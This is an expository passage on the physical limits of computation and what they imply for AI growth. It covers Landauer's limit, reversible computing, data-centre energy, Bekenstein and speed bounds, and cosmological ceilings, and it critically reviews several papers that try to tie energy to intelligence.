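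The bead has two resting places, but charge in this kind of cell has only one, like a marble in a bowl. Storing a 0 or 1 is like holding the marble partway up one side. When the erasure begins, the marble rolls to the bottom and wastes its energy as heat, however gently the rest of the erasure goes. Holding the marble higher makes the two states easier to tell apart but wastes more energy. By Shimizu and colleagues' formulas, an error rate of about one in 700 requires roughly six times the energy of Landauer's limit, and one in 10¹⁵ would require about 45 times. They expect the same problem in most modern electronics, which consists largely of transistors and capacitors.

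Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, moved a tiny whirlpool of current back and forth between two positions in a superconducting film at 4.2 K (−269 °C). Each cycle took as little as four times Landauer's limit in work. This motion doesn't erase anything, but in simulations an erasure took less than ten times the limit. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, puts the energy used at about five times the limit and notes that refrigeration offsets much of the advantage over ordinary chips.

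Refrigeration uses at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves. Landauer's limit is 71 times lower at 4.2 K than at 300 K, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat from something at 4.2 K and release it at 300 K. Each joule of heat from erasure therefore requires 71 joules in total, so an erasure at the limit takes the same energy as it would at room temperature. Real refrigerators need several times more work.

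### How far away the limit is

Dividing a power supply by *kT* ln 2 gives the most bits per second that it could pay to erase. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre then operating, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. For erasures at 300 K, the budgets are:

| Supply | Power in watts | Erasures per second |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain | 20 | 7 × 10²¹ |
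| Colossus 2 | 9.46 × 10⁸ | 3.3 × 10²⁹ |
| All the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| The whole output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |

Actual chips do far less computation with the same power. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, assume that hardware for training language models does 2.5 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per joule, or one per 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, needs about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation at peak speed. Newer chips, and calculations on numbers with fewer bits, need less.

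Four picojoules is about 1.4 billion times Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping only a 16-bit answer erases about 16 bits, so a chip that discards its inputs could become only about 90 million times more efficient. If the energy per operation halved every two years, reaching that limit would take about 53 years.

A single multiplication also involves thousands of logic gates, and moving numbers around a chip often takes more energy than the arithmetic. Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) reports that present chips use over 1,000 times the minimum energy per erased bit, mostly for reliability. Much of the billionfold gap therefore comes from the number of bits a chip erases per useful operation.

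The brain is the best evidence of what can be done with little energy. It runs on 20 watts and has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each synapse passes on about one signal a second, each signal uses 0.2 picojoules. That is still about 70 million times Landauer's limit at body temperature, but a twentieth of Takahashi and Hayashi's figure for an arithmetic operation, though nobody knows how many operations a synaptic signal is equivalent to.

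*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the 1,000 or more that a single AI chip draws. This comparison leaves out how long the work takes. A brain uses 144 kilojoules on a two-hour task, enough to run a 1,000-watt chip for 2 minutes and 24 seconds. If the chip finishes the task in less time than that, it uses less energy than the brain.

Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that training a small language model with a billion parameters took 7.3 billion joules, enough to run a human brain for more than 11 years. An 11-year-old understands far more than that model. But every child has to learn from scratch, while a developer can copy a trained model using almost no energy.

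At the brain's efficiency, the power supplied to Colossus 2 would run 47 million brains, so energy doesn't cap intelligence anywhere near the human level. But having more brains is not the same as having a more intelligent one, and the calculation doesn't show how anyone could build such efficient machines.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, which ordinary computers do constantly, but not to computing in general. For example, an adder that turns 2 and 2 into 4 loses information, since the inputs could also have been 1 and 3. If it also outputs the first input, giving 2 and 4, it loses nothing, because subtracting the first number from the second recovers the other input. Such a step is reversible, and physics sets no minimum heat for it.

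A reversible computer accumulates intermediate results that it cannot erase, and Landauer thought this made reversible computing useless. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts how Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, solved the problem in 1973. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the calculation backwards. This undoes the intermediate results one by one without erasing them, leaving only the input and the answer.

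Running backwards doubles the time, and storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory. In 1989 Bennett showed how to trade time for memory. In a calculation with 1,024 stages, for example, the computer can work through a group of stages, save its current state, and undo the earlier stages in the group to free their memory. If it needs to go back, it recomputes them.

| Method | Stages run, forwards or backwards | Most saved states at once |
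|---|---|---|
| Save every stage | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| Work in 32 groups of 32 | 3,969 | 63 |
| Work in pairs, pairs of pairs and so on | 59,049 | 11 |

Compared with saving every stage, the last method uses about a hundredth of the memory but takes 29 times as long.

According to Quanta Magazine, Hannah Earley gave a rigorous account in 2022 of how much heat a reversible computer must still release, which increases with its speed. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's speed cuts its energy use to a quarter. Two chips at half speed can therefore do the work of one at full speed with half the energy. By the same rule, cutting the energy for the same work a hundredfold takes a hundred times as many chips, each running at a hundredth of the speed. This suits AI, which splits much of its work between chips, but not a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Transistors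 also leak a little current all the time, so below a certain speed, running more slowly wastes energy.

Errors bring back some of the heat that reversible computing avoids. When noise flips a bit, the computer has to locate and correct it. The record of these errors is unpredictable, so the computer can't remove it by running backwards and eventually has to erase it. If one operation in a million flips a bit, the record averages about 0.00002 bits per operation. A reversible computer with that error rate can therefore beat Landauer's limit by a factor of nearly 50,000 at most, and a more reliable one can do better. New information from outside causes a similar problem. A robot that films its surroundings must either keep adding memory or erase old recordings.

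Reversible chips exist, but they are very basic. Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley co-founded, tested one called Ice River in August 2025. Most chips switch voltages abruptly, but Ice River raises and lowers them gradually so that some of the energy returns to its power supply. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Ice River used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder circuit. If this means that an ordinary adder uses 1.41 times as much energy, the two figures agree.

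Earley told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, that the first chip's logic was deliberately simple and the second would aim for competitive performance. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream because it is slow, and using more chips to compensate raises the cost.

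A 30% saving is far smaller than the 4,000-fold saving in Fanatical Futurist's headline, and ordinary chips have often improved by more than 30% from one generation to the next. But Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* predicts that these improvements will soon slow and that further progress will require reversible computing.

### Measuring intelligence per joule

Some researchers want to connect energy to intelligence itself. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, replaces the Legg-Hutter score with a weighted sum of scores on a finite list of tasks, *I*. A system that carries out *N* irreversible operations uses energy *FN* × *kT* ln 2, where *F* is how many times Landauer's limit its hardware uses. Perrier then assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, *I* ≤ *αN*. For a test that lasts a time *τ*, it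 follows that

power/*I* ≥ *F* × *kT* ln 2/(*ατ*).

Suppose each point on the test takes at least 10²⁰ irreversible operations, so that *α* is 10⁻²⁰, and the hardware uses a million times Landauer's limit for each operation. An hour-long test then requires at least 80 watts per point.

The result depends entirely on *α*, and Perrier doesn't measure it for any system. An algorithm that gets the same score from half the operations doubles *α* and halves the minimum power. *α* also changes with the choice of tasks and weights, which is a problem with any single score. Perrier defends the assumption by arguing that planning and reasoning merge possible histories and overwrite memories, which no system can undo without using energy. Programs usually do merge and overwrite, but Bennett showed that they don't have to. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how widely the approach applies.

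A second bound concerns machines that redesign themselves, so it could have mattered a great deal to the singularity argument. If a system changes from design *s*₁ to design *s*₂, the intelligence it gains per joule is, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, supposed to satisfy

Δ*I*/Δ*E* ≤ (1/*τ*)[log(1/*P*) − *K*(*s*₁|*s*₂)] + log(1/*δ*).

*P* is the probability of the change, and *K*(*s*₁|*s*₂) is the length of the shortest program that reconstructs the old design from the new one. The formula can't be right as it stands, because its first term is in bits per unit of time and its second is a pure number, so measuring time in hours instead of seconds changes the bound. It also contains no temperature and nothing that converts bits into joules.

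Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, examines how much a system can save by storing something reusable, such as trained weights or a specialised circuit. In a model where solving problems means searching through all possible programs, *m* bits of information about a class of problems can cut the number of irreversible operations by a factor of at most about 2*ᵐ*. Putting those bits into the system takes at least *m* × *kT* ln 2 of energy. So 100 well-chosen bits could cut the number of operations by a factor of 10³⁰, and storing them could take as little as 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Large AI models hold many billions of bits, so the bound hardly restricts them. Finding out which bits to store takes much more energy than storing them.

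Takahashi and Hayashi are more modest. They offer two measures of efficiency and say that neither is a universal intelligence score. The first is for learning:

(bits learned about the environment)/(energy used).

If a system reuses its memory and starts each round in the same condition, the first measure can't exceed 1/(*kT* ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 K. The second measure, for control, is the information that a system's actions can carry into its later observations, divided by the average energy of those actions. A robot arm that can reliably reach eight distinguishable positions controls log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so if a move takes 6 joules on average, the arm scores half a bit per joule.

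One worked example compares two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and one billion parameters. A model that predicts text better can also compress it into fewer bits. The larger model needs 2.98 bits per token and the smaller one 3.44, so the larger model saves about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so each extra joule saved about 0.1 bits.

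That is more than 10²¹ times below the ceiling, but the comparison means little. If Takahashi and Hayashi had used a trillion tokens of test text instead of a billion, the same two models would have scored 100 bits per joule. They call the figure convention-dependent and recommend it only for comparing systems on the same test. Someone must also specify what counts as the environment, and Takahashi and Hayashi admit that there may be no objective way to do this in complicated real settings. Neither measure shows whether a system uses its knowledge or control to achieve anything.

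Takahashi and Hayashi also explain how a machine could exceed their limit. If it has a supply of blank memory, and the energy used to blank that memory isn't counted, it can copy facts into the memory reversibly and learn any amount with almost no heat. An energy budget is therefore incomplete unless it includes blank memory, which is a kind of fuel.

Other attempts have more basic problems. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (Xu and Li, 2025) assigns an energy cost of *kT* ln 2 to every bit that a system conveys, whether or not it erases anything, which is hard to reconcile with Bennett's result. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) assumes that the complexity of a mental step can't exceed power × time/(*kT* ln 2). For a brain taking a step of a tenth of a second, this limit is about 7 × 10²⁰ bits, roughly a million times what all its synapses could plausibly store.

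### Waste heat

Heat from computers will noticeably warm the Earth long before the computers get near Landauer's limit. Zhu and Zhu argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, its main bottleneck in the coming decades will be the planet's capacity to absorb heat, not data or money. They call the most heat people can safely release *E*_limit and draw several curves that approach or cross it, but they never give it a value.

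Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates about as much back into space. Because the power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, releasing an extra 1% as heat would raise Earth's radiating temperature of 255 K by roughly a quarter of a percent, or 0.6 °C. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air would probably bring the warming to about 2 °C.

One percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts. That is about 60 times all human energy use today, which is about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and equals the consumption of about 1.3 million data centres the size of Colossus 2. If AI used 100 gigawatts and doubled its consumption every year, it would still reach that level in less than 14 years. But it would pass today's total human energy use in the eighth year, so a shortage of power stations would almost certainly stop this growth before waste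 heat did.

A warmer planet radiates more heat, so Earth has no fixed maximum rate of heat loss. Zhu and Zhu's claim that Earth is already losing heat at close to its maximum rate is therefore misleading. The limit is how much warming people and ecosystems can tolerate. Zhu and Zhu could be right that the climate might respond abruptly, but they give no evidence of where that would happen.

The source of the energy also matters. Fossil fuels and nuclear power add new heat, as Zhu and Zhu point out, while solar and wind power mostly redirect heat that the Sun would have supplied anyway. Solar power can still add some heat, because a dark panel absorbs more sunlight than pale desert sand. The direct heat from fossil fuels is a smaller problem than the carbon dioxide from burning them, which traps heat for centuries.

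They also argue that AI could cool the planet by making everything else more efficient. For example, they say that calculating the best routes for 40,000 large ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours and save tens of thousands of tons of fuel. If those figures are right, the fuel saved contains about 10,000 times the energy used by the calculation. But they cite no data for the figures, and one good example doesn't show that AI would save energy overall. They themselves expect cheaper production to increase demand, which could cancel the savings.

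Even strict rules on waste heat would allow far more computing than today. At the brain's efficiency, 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts would run 6 × 10¹³ brains, or about 7,500 for every person alive. At 4 picojoules per operation, that power would support about 3 × 10²⁶ operations a second, more than a million times what Colossus 2 could do at the same efficiency.

Computers in orbit wouldn't warm the Earth, apart from the heat of launching them, but they can lose heat only by radiating it. One side of a radiator at 300 K gives off about 460 watts per square metre, so Colossus 2 would need about two square kilometres of radiating surface. A colder computer has a lower Landauer limit, and space is a natural place to build one, but cold surfaces radiate very little. At 3 K, the same data centre would need a radiator larger than the surface of the Earth.

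## Limits set by speed, memory and distance

A perfectly reversible computer would escape Landauer's limit, but physics would still restrict how fast it could run, how much it could store and how quickly its parts could communicate. These limits are so far above any existing machine that AI won't reach them for decades. They matter to the singularity argument because they bear on whether machine intelligence could grow without limit even in principle.

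### How energy limits speed

To compute anything, a machine has to move from one state to another that is clearly different. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy *E* needs at least *h*/4*E* seconds to do this. (*E* is the energy above the lowest the system can have, and *h* is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.) If every operation requires such a change, a computer can perform at most

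4*E*/*h*

operations a second.

In quantum mechanics, a system's state is a combination of energy levels, each oscillating at a frequency equal to its energy divided by *h*. The state changes only as these oscillations drift out of step, which happens faster when the energies are further apart. The quickest change comes from an equal mix of two levels with energies 0 and 2*E*. After *h*/4*E* seconds, the upper level has completed half a cycle and the two are exactly out of step. The new state is then completely distinguishable from the old one. After another *h*/4*E* seconds, the system returns to its original state.

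A system that passes through a long series of different states, as most computations do, can change state at only half this rate. An extra joule of energy can therefore add at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second. Earlier theorems based the limit on the spread of a system's energy instead of its average. Because the spread can be huge when the average is small, those theorems did not rule out a system with little energy changing arbitrarily fast.

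The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann had conjectured a similar limit in 1962. He combined Einstein's *E* = *mc*² with the uncertainty principle and concluded that no computer or living thing can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second per gram of its mass. With more exact constants, his formula gives 1.36 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second per gram.

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle. It instead applies the newer theorem to a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". If all its mass counts as usable energy, *E* is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and the laptop can perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the energy between many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one runs proportionately slower.

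Even this speed helps little with a blind search. Three hundred on–off switches have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings, and the ultimate laptop would need about 10³² years to try them all at one operation each. With the older shortcuts for 3-SAT, it would finish in less than a trillionth of a second, even if each step took a thousand operations. Bremermann had likewise concluded from his own figure that problems with vast numbers of possibilities call for better methods rather than faster machines.

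*Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) describes the Margolus-Levitin theorem as a fundamental bound and shows that only very special states reach it. But applying the theorem to computers requires the extra assumption that a computer needs a completely distinguishable state for every operation. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that this assumption is false.

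Jordan designed a theoretical quantum computer whose progress through a calculation resembles a wide wave moving along a line, where each point is one step. The wave covers many steps at once, so the computer passes through only about three completely distinguishable states, however long the calculation is. A million steps can take about as long as the theorem's minimum time for flipping one bit. The timing of each step is very uncertain, but the steps still happen in the right order.

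To run ever faster on the same energy, Jordan's computer needs ever stronger forces between its parts, and nobody knows whether it could work in the presence of noise. Jordan doubted that our universe allows unlimited speed, but concluded that energy alone doesn't forbid it. A firm limit also needs assumptions such as a maximum density of information and a maximum speed for signals. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, makes the same point. Lloyd's 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ is therefore a good estimate rather than a proven limit.

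### How much information fits in a region

A memory with *N* distinguishable states can store log₂ *N* bits. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that any region of finite size and energy has only finitely many such states. If a sphere of radius *R* encloses a system whose total energy, including its mass, is *E*, then

bits ≤ 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2),

where *c* is the speed of light and *ħ* is *h*/2π. With ordinary units, this is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and fits in a sphere with a radius of about 7 centimetres, so at most 2.5 × 10⁴² bits would describe it completely, down to the last particle.

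The clearest reason to reject infinite intelligence in a machine of fixed size is that such a machine can have only finitely many different thoughts. A machine with *n* bits has only 2ⁿ states, however well its designers arrange the bits. To have more thoughts, it must become larger or heavier.

Adding mass to a region increases the information it can hold only up to a point. A one-litre sphere becomes a black hole when it contains about seven times the mass of the Earth. It then holds about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits, and physicists think nothing of that size can hold more. A black hole's capacity is proportional to its surface area, at about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre.

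The ultimate laptop would hold far less information than Bekenstein's formula allows. Lloyd imagined all its mass turned into light and counted the ways the light could be arranged, which gave about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Bekenstein's limit for the same mass and volume is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Including other kinds of particle would change Lloyd's estimate little, since even 10,000 times as many kinds would raise it only tenfold.

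### Why nobody can build the ultimate laptop

Lloyd didn't present the ultimate laptop as a design. With its memory in full use, it would be a ball of radiation at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion. One kilogram of matter contains as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb releases, and the machine would have to hold that energy in a litre while controlling every particle.

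Errors would be just as serious a problem. The laptop could get rid of them only by radiating them from its surface, so no more than about one operation in ten billion could go wrong. Even then, by Lloyd's calculation, it would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

Ordinary matter is a more reasonable standard. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. Lloyd estimated that it could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second if each nucleus stored one bit and the normal forces between nuclei and electrons did the computing. But if every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the heat would be about 250 times the sunlight that Earth absorbs, so the computer would have to be almost perfectly reversible. Getting data in and out would also be slow, since reading 10²³ bits one after another at a trillion bits a second would take more than 3,000 years.

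Small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the theorem allows, if *E* counts only the energy of the forces that flip a bit and not the mass of the machine. Ordinary chips run far below this limit. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. In theory, that energy allows 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about a hundred million times a real processor's clock rate. They attribute the difference to the millions of electrons that each operation has to move.

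Reilly and Lloyd also argue that the way to reach human-level AI is to imitate the efficiency of living things rather than enlarge present systems. The physics doesn't support that conclusion. An inefficient machine can still be intelligent if it has enough electricity, and the limits they discuss are far too distant to favour one design over another.

### A mind that waits for its own signals

No signal travels faster than light, so signals take longer to cross a larger machine. In the ultimate laptop, which is about 10 centimetres across, each bit could flip roughly ten billion times before light crossed from one side to the other, so most of the laptop's work would have to be calculations that rarely depend on one another's results.

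Jordan notes that if a computer's parts are packed as densely as possible, the average delay between two of them grows with the cube root of their number. A computer with a thousand times as many parts can do a thousand times as much work, but a message between two typical parts takes ten times as long. The table shows the delays for larger machines and how long they would seem to a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours.

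| Size of the machine | Time for light to cross it | How long that seems at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop, 10 cm | 0.33 nanoseconds | 0.33 milliseconds |
| The Earth | 43 milliseconds | 12 hours |
| The Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| The Milky Way | 100,000 years | 100 billion years |

A planet-sized mind that thought at human speed could be about as unified as a human one, because signals could cross it in a few hundredths of a second, which is as long as nerve signals can take to cross a brain. If it thought a million times faster, the same delay would be equivalent to many hours of human thought, and the mind would be more like a society whose members communicate by letter. That may not matter much, since human science is also the work of people who think separately and communicate slowly, and Genewein and colleagues count collectives of AI systems as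 possible superintelligences. But a collective gains least on problems where each step depends on the one before.

Signal delay also stops the speed explosion. If the first doubling in speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the 59th must finish in less time than light takes to cross a laptop. That is too little time to send an instruction to every part of a machine that size, let alone to design and build a faster one.

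Making the computer smaller reduces the delay, but it also reduces the memory, since Bekenstein's limit falls with the radius. A kilogram of matter compressed as far as possible becomes a black hole about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ metres across. Lloyd calculated that signals could travel round it in less time than a bit takes to flip, so it would act as a single unit. But it would hold only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, the capacity of a few hundred large hard drives. It would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after some 10³² operations.

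Programming a black hole to compute is probably hopeless. Reilly and Lloyd point out that a black hole performs far more operations in its lifetime than it has bits, so it has almost no room to store a record of its errors. For a one-kilogram hole, the error rate would have to be below about one in 10¹⁵. The answer would come out scrambled in the hole's radiation, and unscrambling it might take an impossible amount of computing.

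The alternative to packing matter more tightly is to use more of it. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at nearly the speed of light controls a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it set out. The annual growth of that volume slows to about 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. Between years 100 and 110, the volume grows by a third, while computing power that grew 2.5-fold a year would increase almost 10,000-fold. Expansion into space therefore cannot sustain exponential growth in computing for long, even if matter and energy are spread evenly and the civilisation never stops expanding.

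### The accessible universe

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same limits to everything whose light could have reached us since the big bang. Multiplying the energy in that region by the maximum number of operations per second per joule and by the age of the universe gives about 10¹²⁰ operations. All the matter and radiation could store about 10⁹⁰ bits. If gravity can store information too, the figure rises to about 10¹²⁰ bits, but calculating this properly would require a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has.

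A limit on the number of operations a computer can perform is a poor guide to the limit on its skill. Bremermann quoted an estimate that chess has roughly 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves. By that estimate, a computer made of the whole observable universe could barely have examined each sequence once, yet a program on an ordinary computer can beat the world champion.

The accelerating expansion of the universe also limits how much energy a civilisation can ever collect. Galaxies beyond a certain distance, the horizon, recede faster than light and are permanently out of reach. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, imagined a civilisation that sends out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. The beams can return only from within half the distance to the horizon, a region that contains an eighth of the volume.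 The expansion also stretches the radiation on its way back, which removes seven-eighths of its energy on average. The civilisation could therefore collect 1/64 of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

The horizon also gives off a faint glow, which keeps everything about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. A computer can't stay colder than this without constantly using energy. Dividing the available energy by the minimum energy needed to process a bit at that temperature gives a total of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the entire future. Computing at distant sites and sending back only the results avoids the losses from stretching, but each distant computer has limited time before it loses contact, so this method processes only about a sixth as many bits in total.

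Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, can't last more than 600 years, which is the time about 400 doublings would take at 18 months each. The count starts from a single bit, so the time left is shorter.

Some physicists have looked for ways around such limits. Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979 that living things could think forever on a finite store of energy by thinking ever more slowly as the universe cooled. If each period of activity uses half of the remaining energy, the store never runs out, and each thought takes less energy as the temperature falls. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) explains that this fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, because the temperature then stops falling, and so does the energy needed for each thought. It also describes the "omega-point theory", in which a collapsing universe allows unlimited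 memory and computing in a finite time, but our universe is expanding at an accelerating rate.

Reversible computing looks more promising because it could avoid the minimum energy requirement, but Krauss and Starkman raised two objections in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. A civilisation with finite information can perform only a finite number of different computations, so it would eventually repeat itself. A mind with finite memory also has to erase something to make new observations. Erasing uses energy, and they argued that the total energy any civilisation can collect is finite however the universe expands.

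These calculations rely on current cosmology, and a new theory of gravity or of the universe's accelerating expansion could change them. Unless that happens, intelligence in our universe can't rise forever in any sense that requires ever more computing.

### How long growth could last

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years and a 10²⁰-fold increase takes about fifty. The table is calculated from the data centre Colossus 2, which could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 4 picojoules each, assuming its computing power keeps growing at the same rate.

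| Possible ceiling | Operations a second | Orders of magnitude above Colossus 2 | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, at 4 picojoules per operation | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 | 15 |
| All of the Sun's output, at 4 picojoules per operation | 10³⁸ | 18 | 44 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, by Lloyd's estimate | 10⁴⁰ | 20 | 49 |
| The ultimate laptop | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 30 | 76 |
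| The mass of the Earth at the same limit | 3 × 10⁷⁵ | 55 | 139 |

The comparison is rough, because one arithmetic operation on a chip involves thousands of the simple operations that Lloyd counts. Correcting for this would bring the last three ceilings about a decade closer. The table still shows that growth at anything like the present rate must end within a lifetime or two, even if the laws of physics are the only obstacle. In practice, shortages of electricity, factories and money would slow growth much earlier.

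Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, explain how physical limits can rule out infinite capability at a finite date. The hyperbolic curve described earlier starts at 1 and becomes infinite after ten years. If limits on power and data transfer prevent it from growing by more than 5 units a year, it reaches that rate after about eight and a half years, at a level of about 7, and then rises in a straight line.

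The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends on the scale used to measure capability. Jafari and colleagues measure it by how close a system's errors are to the lowest achievable level. That scale has a maximum, so capability measured on it could never be infinite, even with unlimited power. If capability were instead measured by the average number of tasks between failures, it could become infinite even with limited power. Physics limits operations and bits, but deriving a limit on intelligence also requires an account of how much intelligence they can produce.

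### Twenty equal steps

The link between computing and intelligence may be weak. Genewein and colleagues note that AI progress will be slow if linear gains in capability require exponentially more effective compute, but that capability will grow exponentially if it rises in proportion to effective compute. In the first case, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of capability, so an increase of twenty orders of magnitude adds only twenty equal steps.

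ENIAC performed about 5,000 additions a second in 1945, and Colossus 2 is 16 or 17 steps above it. Twenty more steps would therefore be a larger increase in speed than electronic computing has achieved in its whole history. Whether that is a lot depends on how much each step improves what computers can do, and much of the improvement since 1945 came from better programs.

The effect of twenty tenfold increases in computing would vary greatly by task. A planner that blindly searches 30 options at each move would search only 13 or 14 moves further ahead. Under the scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, a language model's loss would fall to a tenth of its present value, unless it reached its minimum first. If each tenfold increase added 200 Elo points to a chess program, it would gain 4,000 points in total, which implies odds of ten billion to one in its favor against the original program.

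Better algorithms add to these steps without using more energy or matter. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, a rate that would cover twenty orders of magnitude in twenty years. More than half of that growth comes from better chips and algorithms rather than more spending on hardware. But an algorithm can't be better than the best possible one for its task, so this source of growth has limits too.

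### A ceiling far above the brain

None of this defeats Good's and Chalmers's argument, which requires only that any limit be far above us, or Hutter's expectation that intelligence above ours is possible. Physical estimates support both. A brain's synapses pass on roughly 10¹⁴ signals a second, while Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. A machine that achieved only a billionth of a billionth of that would still perform 100 million operations for every signal in a brain. Even if it took a thousand operations to match each signal, the machine would be 100,000 times as fast as the brain.

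The limits of physics therefore don't show that intelligence can't go far beyond ours. Showing that would take a different argument, such as diminishing returns from extra computing or tasks that leave little room for improvement.

But room for more computing power isn't necessarily room for more intelligence. Colossus 2 already performs about two million operations for every signal between cells in a human brain, and nobody thinks the AI systems running on it are two million times as intelligent as a person. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light and the limits of Landauer, Bremermann and Bekenstein among the constraints on any superintelligence, but they add that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a particular feat is possible, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain.
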